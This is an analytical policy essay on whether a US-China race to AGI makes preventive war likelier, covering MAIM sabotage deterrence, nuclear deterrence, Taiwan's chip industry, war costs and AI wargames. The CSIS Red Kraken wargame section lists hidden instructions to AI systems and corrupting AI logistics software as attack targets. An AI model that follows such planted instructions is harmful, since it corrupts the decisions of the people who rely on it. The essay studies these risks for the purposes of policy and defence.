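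American analysts have begun to discuss attacking China's AI programme. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that officials hold an exercise to work out when and how Washington might try to halt a Chinese AGI project. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), a machine-written summary for a monitor of AI incidents, wrongly describes this as a recommendation of military strikes. Proposing an exercise is a much weaker step than proposing a strike, but a Chinese official who read the headline might believe it without checking.

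CNAS also concludes that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence at a reasonable cost. This conclusion lowers the first of the four variables. If Washington accepted CNAS's conclusion, the case for an attack would be weak in most circumstances.

RAND found the danger of attack greatest when leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages, rapid change and a lasting reward for coming first. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes from this that experts who teach governments how powerful AI may become could make an attack more likely, even if everything they say is true. Keeping governments ignorant would be a poor remedy, since it would leave them unprepared for AI's other dangers. But people who tell officials that AI will have one permanent winner are encouraging almost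 exactly the beliefs that RAND found most dangerous.

### Deterrence by threats of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think that the threat of attack could prevent conflict. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). They argue that states will fear a rival with the only superintelligence, because it could dominate everyone else or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. As Delaney describes the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, states will act before that happens, by launching cyberattacks on the rival's data centres or even bombing its computing and energy infrastructure. On this reasoning, if every state expects such attacks, none will try to build superintelligence alone.

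Sabotage under this plan could range from secretly spoiling a training run to destroying a power supply. The plan also includes staying competitive and keeping advanced chips from terrorists and other dangerous users. It therefore supports some chip controls, while warning against the race for dominance that critics say such controls cause.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND published a reply in 2025, and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats its main objections. It argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for when to strike. A country might also expect to reach superintelligence before it was attacked and use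 it to block the attack, which would give it a reason to hurry.

Mazarr and colleagues worry most that MAIM would be unstable. They argue that each government would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", ready to attack over ambiguous evidence. They also think the Cold War analogy is backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

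These objections partly conflict, since a threat that nobody believes seems unlikely to put anyone on a hair trigger. But a government can doubt that its rival will attack and still prepare for the possibility, and its preparations can alarm the rival. The objection about hundreds of targets also applies less to a cyberattack on one important training run. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival's programme, and there is no historical case to settle the question.

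Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it did so during a war and neither country has nuclear weapons, so the attacks show only that data centres are easy to hit. Root's model, in which a single round ends in mutual sabotage, suggests that governments might carry out threats of sabotage instead of just making them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal depends on governments being frightened enough to make these threats believable without acting on them early.

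### Whether nuclear deterrents would survive

Fearon, whose 1995 article explains why shifts in power can cause wars, doubts that AGI would produce that kind of shift. He argues this in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. North Korea has 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the outcome. With nuclear weapons, he argues, it is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Even if AGI made one country's economy and army ten times stronger, the other could still compete by accepting more of that risk.

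To escape this, a country with AGI would need to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used, or stop almost all of them from arriving. Fearon thinks neither is likely. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at nearly the same moment. It would depend on thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it against the real target. If an operation had a thousand independent steps, each 99.9 per cent reliable, there would be only about a 37 per cent chance that all of them worked. Some failures might not matter, but a single surviving submarine could destroy several cities.

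The defender can also make a first strike harder. It can disconnect its command systems from outside networks, deploy decoys, and choose its plans by a coin toss that no computer can observe. If the oceans became transparent to sensors, Russia could keep missile submarines in Lake Baikal. A near-perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled in by boat. In notes on a podcast discussion of the same question, Rodriguez also stresses that nobody can test a first strike, but suggests that cyberattacks on the networks linking leaders to their weapons may be the most plausible way around a deterrent.

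Fearon concludes that reaching AGI first would not give a country the sudden military advantage that could justify panic, racing or preventive attacks. He makes an exception for AGI that could control people's minds, which would defeat most defences, although he notes that nuclear weapons would then be one problem among many. He also allows that AGI might make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed until the other side adapted. He expects states to take countermeasures, some of which would be frightening in themselves. A country could restore deterrence by hiding nuclear weapons in its rival's cities, but if the rival found one during a crisis, war could follow.

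His argument is convincing about a country that has good nuclear forces and time to improve them, but it is less informative about what leaders will believe. In the same collection, Mueller distinguishes what AGI can do from what decision-makers think it can do, and warns that a government may attack to stop a first strike that was never possible. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, adds that a state which thought its deterrent was about to fail might feel it had to strike first.

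Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba in 1962, and they think either country might take a similar risk to stop the other from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the other's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed.

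They also describe dangers that need no deliberate decision to attack. A weaker state that is losing ground might let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system, which would have helped to order retaliation if the leadership were dead. Or one country might secretly break into another's military networks, so that both entered a crisis expecting to win. They add that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

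Fearon disagrees with Rendall and colleagues less than it seems. He mostly asks whether a disarming strike would work, and he accepts that fear of one could be dangerous in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues ask what frightened governments might do before anyone knows whether it would work. They also doubt that people can predict what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear arsenal, and compare the attempt to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair reason to avoid certainty, but not a reason to think that such a weapon is likely.

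### Speed, secrecy and miscalculation

In the same collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that slowing AI development could make conflict more likely. She thinks the greatest danger comes before AGI, when each government is unsure what the other has built, what it intends and what it would not tolerate. The longer this uncertainty lasts, the more chances they have to misjudge each other. She compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

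Kreps also expects AGI to help once it arrives. A government could use it to work out how a rival would react to a blockade, or to find effects of its own sanctions that it had overlooked. If rivals used similar methods and assumptions, they might at least agree about the likely results of a military move. She thinks they would need some common rules for testing and reporting, but wouldn't need to share their systems.

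Kreps wants development to be both fast and open enough for governments to follow benchmark results, the scale of training and other signs of progress. Openness seems to reduce the risk of attack more than speed does. Better information helped to end fears of a missile gap, and it would have done so whatever the pace of development. A fast, secret race would shorten the period of uncertainty but give each side less time to correct a mistake. RAND also found that preventive attacks are more likely when leaders expect rapid change.

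Kreps acknowledges that openness has its own prisoner's dilemma, because a country that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. She also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, but Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect it within a decade. If that forecast is right, the uncertain period will be short anyway, so there is less to gain from shortening it further. Contrary to Kreps, Brundage argues that hurried companies are already cutting corners on safety and that faster progress will make their mistakes more serious.

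### Whether the leader can promise restraint

If wars begin because a rising state can't make a believable promise, the obvious remedy is to find a promise that its rivals would believe. Patell and Guest propose that the United States show it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, which they call "trampling", even if it could. They argue that providing this assurance would be in America's own interest, because a preventive war with China would do the United States enormous harm even if it won.

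Leaders can give themselves a reason to keep a promise, for example by making it publicly, so that breaking it would lose them the trust of allies. Patell and Guest call this tying hands. They also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make trampling difficult or impossible. The government could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern its AI models, limit what its chips can do, or require more officials to approve dangerous uses. Some of their other ideas depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

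Patell and Guest acknowledge that it would be hard to make promises credible. One difficulty, which they call the power shift problem, is that a country that expected to dominate the world could break almost any promise, because the loss of reputation would seem trivial by comparison. Intentions can also change. Beijing might trust one American president and still worry about the next, or about how overwhelming power would change either of them. And since private companies, not the US government, build the leading models, Washington would have to convince China that it could restrain those companies. Chinese military researchers already treated DeepMind's AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as a sign of American state power.

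Even an imperfect promise might be enough to prevent an attack, however. China has a reason to attack only if it fears three things at once: that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, and that it would use it to dominate China. Suppose a Chinese leader thinks the chance of each is one in two, given the ones before it. The chance of all three is then one in eight. If American restraint reduced the last chance to one in five, the chance of all three would fall to one in twenty. That might be too low to justify a war that could turn nuclear, particularly if Chinese leaders expected any American advantage to be temporary.

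These figures are only an illustration, but they show why rhetoric matters even if nobody fully believes it. By claiming that "whoever wins AI wins," Trump tells Chinese leaders that the United States thinks winning the AI race would be decisive, though he says nothing about trampling China. This raises one of the three chances without lowering the others.

Mazarr also wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, but he would rely less on trust. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many uneven steps, with no single moment at which one country could impose its will. He concedes that a clear threshold could change this, and that leaders might wrongly believe in one. His main safeguard is therefore resilience, which includes spreading out data centres, protecting them and keeping spares. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk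 and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends that the United States prepare to survive the arrival of AGI, whatever course it takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

Resilience would make an attack less likely to work and therefore less tempting. It would also undermine MAIM, which depends on AI programmes remaining vulnerable. The leading state could race without fearing sabotage, and its rival might strike before the protection was complete. Building resilience gradually and on both sides would reduce that risk. But Washington would have to accept Chinese data centres it could not easily destroy, as it came to accept Soviet missiles it could not destroy.

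## Chip supply and military evidence: does the race make war over Taiwan likelier?

A Chinese strike on data centres in Virginia or Texas would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. An attack on Taiwan would not, yet it could stop the supply of almost all the chips those data centres use. There are four ways in which the AI contest might help to cause a war there:

- China attacks to cut American companies off from chips before they reach AGI.
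- China attacks to take over Taiwan's chip industry.
- Chip controls leave China with less to lose if a war destroys the factories.
- Dependence on the factories makes Washington readier to fight, which either deters Beijing or provokes it.

Chip controls have made it harder for China to buy Taiwan's best chips, but there is little sign that this has made China more willing to fight. The idea that China would attack Taiwan to cut off America's chip supply is conjecture, and most of the evidence counts against the idea that it would attack to capture the factories. The United States does depend on Taiwan's chips, but this has not visibly made the current administration more willing to defend the island.

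### Who needs Taiwan's chips

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other companies design. It produces more than 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips and had more than 70 per cent of the contract chipmaking market in 2025, according to the Global Taiwan Institute (2026). Bloomberg Economics (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips, which process data rather than store it, at 62 per cent. That estimate is based on factory capacity in 2024 and probably on a broader definition of "most advanced". The higher figure is closer for the processors that train leading AI models. Virtually all of them came from Taiwan in August 2025, according to *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025).

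AI processors also need advanced packaging, which joins them to stacks of memory. TSMC has raised its capacity target for CoWoS, its main advanced packaging method, to 125,000 wafers (silicon discs that each hold many chips) a month, according to Zeng (2026) of the market research firm IDC. American companies still depend on Taiwan even for chips made in Arizona, because TSMC has had to send them back to the island for packaging.

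Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system relies on 150 Taiwanese suppliers, and OpenAI turned to TSMC to make its first in-house AI chip, as Sherry Hsiao reports for the Council on Foreign Relations in *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (2026).

China also depends on Taiwan, mostly for less advanced chips. It gets about 36 per cent of its imported chips from the island, according to the news site Domino Theory. American rules have made it hard for Chinese companies to buy TSMC's most advanced products. Even when Washington relaxes those rules, the chips still come from Taiwan, since TSMC makes the H200s that Nvidia has sold to China.

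### Attacking to stop American AI

Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, warned that if China took the threat of Western domination through AI seriously, it might seize Taiwan or disrupt chip production. Triolo described a similar scenario in *The Cairo Review* a year later. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick make the fullest case, arguing that a war could give Beijing both unification with Taiwan and a more even contest in AI. Xi has told his forces to be ready to take Taiwan by 2027, which is also about when some Silicon Valley executives expect AGI. But Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect politics to matter most in any Chinese decision.

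Xi would go to war for this reason only if he believed that AGI is near, that the first country to get it will dominate, and that China can't catch up in any other way. AGI is one research goal among many in China's plans, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick concede that Beijing may think AGI is overhyped. China also isn't falling hopelessly behind, since most observers measure the American lead in months, according to Hsiao.

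Xi would also have to believe that a chip shortage would stop the Americans in time. After an attack on Taiwan, American companies would keep the chips they already have. According to *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026), the United States has about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China about 15 per cent, although the Federal Reserve considers the data uncertain. If American computing power stopped growing after an attack while China's doubled every year, China would still need more than two years to catch up. Cloud companies usually expect servers to last five or six years, so most of the American stock would still be working by then.

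China would also struggle to double its computing power in wartime, because it would lose its imports of American chips, both legal and smuggled, and American forces might bomb its chip plants. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online post that describes itself as mostly speculation, suggests that the United States might keep much of its lead even without Taiwanese chips.

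A long shortage would still slow American AI. The post cites one estimate that other manufacturers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a much more pessimistic one that world processor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. With estimates this far apart, Chinese planners couldn't know how much time an attack would gain them.

Beijing would struggle to time an attack on Taiwan in any case. If AGI were six months away, American companies would probably already have the chips they needed, so an attack would come too late. If AGI were ten years away, a chip shortage would do more harm, but China would have time to develop its own chips and wouldn't need a war. An attack makes sense only if AGI is perhaps two to four years away, and no government can predict its arrival that precisely.

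China could also interrupt chip production at less risk than by invading, through sabotage, a cyberattack on the power supply or a blockade. If it wanted only to cut off America's chip supply, it would probably try one of these first, although any of them could lead to a wider war.

None of these writers cites a Chinese official or document that proposes attacking Taiwan to slow American AI, so this motive for war is conjecture, though coherent. It depends almost entirely on what Chinese leaders believe, so American talk of a permanent winner could make it more plausible.

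### Capturing the factories

Some people fear that China would take over TSMC's plants, stop exports to the United States and use the chips to modernise its own military, according to a Council on Foreign Relations article that argues against threatening to destroy the plants. This would work only if the plants survived an invasion and kept running.

Captured chip plants would need constant help from countries that would probably be hostile. Pham and Scholten list the main suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and it needs light sources and optics from the German companies Trumpf and Zeiss. Chip designers use mostly American software, and TSMC buys speciality chemicals from Japan. A captured plant could run only until it used up its stocks or an important machine broke down. Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors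 are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) likewise concludes that China could not resume production without these suppliers.

ASML and TSMC can reportedly also disable the machines remotely. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that "nobody can control TSMC by force".

The fighting might ruin Taiwan's chip plants anyway. Bloomberg Economics notes that many military targets are close to economic ones, that cyberattacks could cut off power and water, and that engineers might refuse to work during a siege. Much of TSMC's advantage also reportedly comes from the knowledge of a small number of employees. China might persuade or force some of them to help, but rebuilding the whole workforce after a war would be much harder.

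Beijing isn't acting as if it expects to own Taiwan's chip factories. According to Hsiao, Chinese regulators are considering a rule that would stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using overseas foundries, including TSMC, to make their chips. If China planned to rely on Taiwan's factories, it would have little reason to make its companies do without them.

China might have a better chance of taking over Taiwan's chip industry without an invasion. In a scenario from the Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon*, Chinese military pressure on shipping and air traffic reduces TSMC's market value from $700 billion to $300 billion. A buyer with credit from China's sovereign wealth fund then offers to buy 51 per cent of the company. Beijing promises to protect shipping and air traffic if TSMC and Taipei accept. The factories would be undamaged and the staff might stay. But the Dutch,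 Japanese and American governments could still cut off supplies, and the scheme would fail if Washington broke the blockade.

Most of the evidence therefore counts against an attack to capture the industry. A remote off switch that made the plants useless to an invader would deter a government that wanted the chips for itself. But if the government only wanted to keep chips from Americans, shutting down the plants would partly achieve its goal.

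### The silicon shield

The "silicon shield" is the theory that China won't attack Taiwan because a war would destroy chip factories that China depends on. If the theory is right, chip controls could make an attack more likely, because the less China can buy from TSMC, the less it has to lose. A threat to cut off supplies also has little force once Washington has cut them off.

Pham and Scholten offer a broader version, which they call the "silicon testudo" after the Roman formation of interlocking shields. They argue that China's need for the whole network of suppliers behind TSMC restrains it. In a separate study, they found that trade still discourages military conflict, but that a country's ability to replace its imports matters more than how much it trades. They think broad controls push China to replace its imports and so weaken the restraint. They would limit controls to technology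 with direct military uses and set out in advance the conditions for lifting them.

The economic half of this argument is partly right, because the controls have reduced what China can buy from TSMC. But in 2015, seven years before the chip controls, China had already set a target of making 70 per cent of its chips at home by 2025, which it missed by a wide margin. Its limits on H200 purchases suggest that China is now doing at least as much as the United States to reduce Chinese dependence on foreign chips.

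China would still suffer badly from a war. American controls don't affect most of its purchases of the ordinary Taiwanese chips used in cars, phones and appliances. In Bloomberg Economics' model of a war, a chip shortage cuts output by 30 per cent in the Chinese manufacturing that uses these chips, and China also loses most of its trade with the rich democracies. Access to the best AI processors accounts for only a small part of these losses. Pham and Scholten accept that the controls haven't ended China's dependence on Western suppliers. They cite assessments that China won't have a working extreme ultraviolet machine of its own before 2030.

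The military half of the argument is much weaker, because it is doubtful that chips ever restrained Beijing. Another Council on Foreign Relations article argues that the factories are unlikely to protect Taiwan, and that China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, whatever the economic damage. According to Domino Theory, several Taiwanese scholars and politicians agree that China's reasons for wanting the island have nothing to do with chips. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shows that a leader may accept large economic losses for territory, although Russia found other customers for its oil more easily than China could replace ASML as a supplier.

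Chip controls have therefore probably slightly reduced what China would lose in a war. There is no direct evidence that this has changed Beijing's plans.

### Would Washington fight for chips?

Hsiao argues that the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing, which wanted the island long before the race began. American dependence on Taiwan's chips could therefore make the United States readier to fight. If Beijing believed that, it might be more cautious, because American intervention is one of the main things that could defeat an invasion.

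Beijing might also conclude that time was running out. Defense Priorities argues that further American efforts to deter China may encourage it to use force before its prospects get worse. Japan reasoned similarly in 1941. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) notes that Beijing believes the United States is trying to use Taiwan to undermine China's rise, and that it threatens force partly to counter this. If Americans described Taiwan mainly as their source of chips for beating China, they would give Beijing more reason to believe this.

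But both arguments hold only if the United States has become more willing to fight, and the recent record suggests otherwise. Trump said in his 2024 campaign that Taiwan should pay for its defence. Since visiting Beijing in May 2026, he has held back a $14 billion arms package for the island and called it a "negotiating chip". In a 2025 speech, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised that the United States would "fight and win" if deterrence failed. A year later he did not mention Taiwan, according to Strategic Analysis Australia's *What a Taiwan war would mean*. When asked about the arms package, he said the decision was Trump's.

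All of this happened while American AI companies were buying as many Taiwanese chips as they could get. Dependence on those chips may even make Washington more reluctant to fight, since a war to save the factories could easily destroy them. A president who valued the chips more than the island might prefer a deal. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* describes a hypothetical settlement in which the United States loosens its export controls after China blockades Taiwan or takes some outlying islands.

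### Sovereignty, politics and the military balance

American intelligence agencies explain China's choices over Taiwan without referring to AI. In their March 2026 annual threat assessment, they judged that Chinese leaders did not currently plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification. They expected Beijing to consider its military's readiness, Taiwan's actions and politics, and whether the United States would intervene. In the section on Taiwan, they mention semiconductors only as something a war might disrupt.

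By October, US officials thought an invasion before 2028 was increasingly unlikely, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). Xi's anti-corruption campaign has reduced a seven-member military commission to two active members, including himself. One official said an invasion would probably be the most difficult military operation since Normandy, and that many pieces were still missing. Beijing also wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election. The official expects 2028 to become "pretty sporty" if the governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which champions Taiwan's separate identity, wins a fourth term in a row.

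The DPP then won 10 of the 22 top local posts in the elections on 28 November, up from five in 2022. Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*, judges that this makes a DPP victory in 2028 more likely. If the officials who spoke to Reuters are right about what matters to Beijing, the risk of war after 2028 has risen for a reason unrelated to AI.

Chinese statements also concern sovereignty. When Xi met Trump in May 2026, he warned that mishandling Taiwan could lead to conflict and called it "the most important issue in China-U.S. relations", according to Chinese state media. AFP's *China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027, US intel report* (2026) records that a foreign ministry spokesman responded to the March American threat assessment by saying Taiwan was China's internal affair. Beijing would probably say this whatever its private motives, so the statements alone are weak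 evidence of them. Its past behaviour is better evidence. China shelled islands held by Taiwan in the 1950s and fired missiles into nearby waters in 1995 and 1996, decades before AI chips became strategically important.

Some experts think the American agencies are too relaxed. The Washington Times (2026) quotes China specialists who call the March assessment faulty. The Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, objects that the agencies discussed only invasion, although China could also use a blockade, missile strikes or attacks on infrastructure. That matters for AI because a government trying to cut off American chips would be more likely to begin with those methods. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China expected to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027, according to the text in Small Wars Journal. But the Pentagon was describing a capability China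 hopes to have, while the intelligence agencies were describing its plans.

Bloomberg Economics does not think war is imminent but expects the risk to keep growing. China now has the world's largest navy and would be fighting close to home, while American ships would have to cross an ocean. Most people in Taiwan see themselves as Taiwanese rather than Chinese, and Beijing is losing patience. The risk of war would keep growing even if AI progress stopped.

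A war could therefore begin before either government takes AGI seriously, which is the main argument of *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*. When the post appeared, users of the prediction market Manifold gave a 22 per cent chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37 per cent before 2030. The writer thought the 2027 figure was a little high, and officials' recent views support that. The post also describes how AI could make such a war worse. Leaders who came to believe in AGI during the fighting might attack chip plants and data centres that they would otherwise have spared.

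### What a war would cost

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6 per cent of global GDP.

| Economy | Fall in GDP in the first year |
|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40% |
| South Korea | 23% |
| Japan | 14.7% |
| China | 11% |
| European Union | 10.9% |
| India | 8% |
| United States | 6.6% |
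| United Kingdom | 6.1% |

Bloomberg's figure for Taiwan is an assumption based on losses in other modern wars. The other figures come from models of three kinds of damage, the first of which is a shortage of chips. Bloomberg assumes that the world loses all of Taiwan's production, that China stops its own chip exports, and that output falls in line with the supply of chips. Outside China, production of advanced electronics falls by 75 per cent and production in other industries that use chips, such as carmaking, by 65 per cent.

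The second is lost trade. The United States and China stop trading completely, American allies put 50 per cent tariffs on Chinese goods, China retaliates, and fighting disrupts ports across East Asia. The third is a financial panic about as severe as the one after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Bloomberg thinks the war might last only a few months, but it calculates the losses over a full year.

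The true cost could be lower than Bloomberg's estimate if companies had stockpiled chips, but it could also be much higher. The estimate excludes a Chinese ban on exports of minerals and magnets, which would probably come at once, and assumes that neither country strikes the other's homeland or uses nuclear weapons. Bloomberg also thinks a collapse in AI share prices could do more damage than its model allows for. If every industry that depends on chips stopped production, the loss would exceed 15 per cent of world GDP.

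Bloomberg's earlier estimates were similar, at about $10 trillion for a war and $5 trillion for a blockade, according to MUFG's *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024).

In this model, China loses a larger share of its economy than the United States does. War would therefore be a very expensive way for China to catch up in AI, and only a leader who thought AGI would decide everything could consider it worthwhile. But the total economic loss is so large that even a small increase in risk matters. If the race framing raised the chance of such a war by one percentage point, the expected loss, excluding deaths, would be about $106 billion.

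### Chip plants in Arizona

TSMC opened an advanced plant in Arizona in late 2024 and began making chips there for Nvidia the next year. It has promised more than $100 billion for further American factories, packaging plants and research. Trump expects the United States to have half of the chipmaking business by the end of his term in 2029. His administration also aims to meet 40 per cent of American demand for advanced chips from domestic plants by then, a shift Taiwan has called impossible, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*.

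Progress will probably be slower. Hsiao points to shortages of workers and water, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubted in 2025 that the United States could achieve any real independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. According to another Stimson Center article, the United States will probably need decades to develop advantages like Taiwan's skilled workforce and cluster of suppliers.

Once American plants can meet more of the demand for chips, China will gain less by cutting off Taiwan. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick worry about the years before that. If Beijing wants to stop American AI by attacking Taiwan, each new factory in Arizona gives it a reason to attack sooner, a familiar problem with states that expect their position to weaken. But this applies only if Beijing has that aim, and nothing in the public record shows that it does.

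Others worry that the Arizona plants will leave Taiwan less protected, because the United States would have less reason to defend the island if it could make its own chips. Pham and Scholten think the danger depends on how much production moves. They see a TSMC plant in Arizona as a sensible precaution, since the plant would still need Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals, but they oppose copying the whole supply chain in America. TSMC keeps its most advanced research and trial production in Taiwan, and Haver Analytics argues that its foreign factories strengthen the island's position. The way Washington has pursued the move may have done more harm than the factories, as the Stimson Center finds that the administration's pressure has reduced Taiwanese trust in the United States.

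Taiwan's chips probably protect it less than this debate suggests, since American dependence on them hasn't stopped Trump from holding back weapons. Taiwan's location, its democracy and the credibility of American promises to Japan and other allies would still matter even if Arizona made every chip Nvidia sells.

The new factories would reduce the damage from a war, whatever caused it. Bloomberg Economics calculates that losing Taiwan's chips in 2026 would put up to 1.9 million vehicles from BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen at risk. By 2030, with additional advanced chip factories open in the United States and Europe, that number would fall to about a million.

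## Wargames and simulations: what players do when one side pulls ahead

No government has yet had to decide what to do about a rival on the verge of AGI, so researchers study the decision through wargames, in which players take the parts of governments or companies and work through an invented crisis. The games about AI support one part of the critics' case, because players who think AGI will give the first country a lasting advantage tend to recommend riskier measures than players who don't. But the games are poor evidence of how often a real government would attack.

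### The team that is losing

Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and became a more structured tabletop game a year later. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. All are trying to develop "radically transformative AI", which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

Over four years and 43 games, the facilitators grew more worried about direct military conflict. They found that a state that is behind may attack when its rival seems about to deploy such a system, as Triolo fears. Teams repeatedly reached international agreements but struggled to make them last. The facilitators also came to regard cybersecurity as critical, because a team that can steal its rival's model has less reason to bomb the data centre.

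These findings are the facilitators' judgement, not a count of attacks under controlled conditions. Facilitators also help decide what happens when a team tries something drastic, so one who has come to expect attacks may make attacking look more sensible. Every side in the games is also pursuing transformative AI, so a player who believed that China's leaders mostly want AI in factories and hospitals would find it hard to play them that way.

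Burdette and Demelash saw more danger when a country already had a monopoly on AGI. Intelligence Rising doesn't really contradict them, because the game is about the approach to transformative AI, and no player is its only owner for long.

### American advisers and a Chinese crash programme

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for officials, executives and academics. At an earlier stage of the programme, Girven counted 52 two-hour runs of nine crisis scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a run.

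*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario called Two Moonshots, which RAND used in six of its runs. The players advise the American president, and someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion. First they learn from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support.

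What players recommended depended heavily on what they thought AGI was worth. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered steps that would help American AI but make relations with China less stable in a crisis. Players who worried more about the safety of the technology were willing to give up some of America's lead for an "entente" with Beijing. (Amodei had used the same word for an alliance that would keep chips from China.)

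This is the most direct evidence for the claim that belief in a decisive prize makes officials take more risks. But it is only a correlation, because the players held their beliefs before the game began. Someone who already distrusts China may be more likely both to think AGI is decisive and to favour aggressive measures. A better test would be to give many groups the same crisis, telling half of them that the first country to reach AGI would stay ahead for good and the rest that its rival would catch up within a year.

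RAND's Breakwater game, from April 2026, is closer to the question of war because it deals with preventive cyberattacks and with how beliefs about AGI's arrival affect risk-taking. But when AGI arrives is a separate question from how much the winner gains, and a government could expect AGI next year and still find second place acceptable.

Players in Two Moonshots also proposed much that was fairly tame. They often wanted more capital investment and looser energy regulations, and they discussed giving AI companies access to classified data. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI gives a lasting advantage. Predd and colleagues add that players' sense of how much time they had depended on how they defined AGI. A company that used the term loosely could therefore rush a government into taking risks.

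No one plays China in Two Moonshots. The Chinese programme is part of the scenario, so the players never learn how China would respond to their measures. The exercise can therefore show what makes American advisers more aggressive, but not whether their aggression would start a spiral of escalation.

### An AI agent plays Beijing

CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a game that members of two US House committees played on 21 July 2026 about a Taiwan crisis in the summer of 2027. A bipartisan group played Washington against an AI agent, also called Red Kraken, that the designers had trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. At the start, the Chinese military has effectively quarantined Taiwan, and American intelligence has detected preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks that the United States would need to mobilise.

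Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports, railways and airports. The other five involved newer weaknesses, such as stolen credentials, false sensor readings and hidden instructions to AI systems. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

The game had three moves:

1. The Americans spread their defences widely. The agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days, while trains and planes kept running.
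2. The Americans protected the main transport hubs but left commercial services exposed. The agent attacked ports again, along with logistics software and the IT companies that connect shippers with the military.
3. The Americans again defended a wide range of targets. The agent went after undefended AI software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo, so that American planners would be working from corrupted information.

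The result depends a lot on the rules. A defender with ten targets will usually be weak somewhere, and the attacker could learn where from each American move. The game also can't show whether a lead in AI makes China more likely to attack, because Beijing had already moved against Taiwan when play began and neither side was about to reach AGI.

The game does illustrate one way a Taiwan crisis could get out of control. American leaders lose days they need for mobilising while they try to work out whether a port failure is a signal, preparation for war or the start of an attack. That danger comes from relying on vulnerable software, and it would exist even if nobody were racing to AGI.

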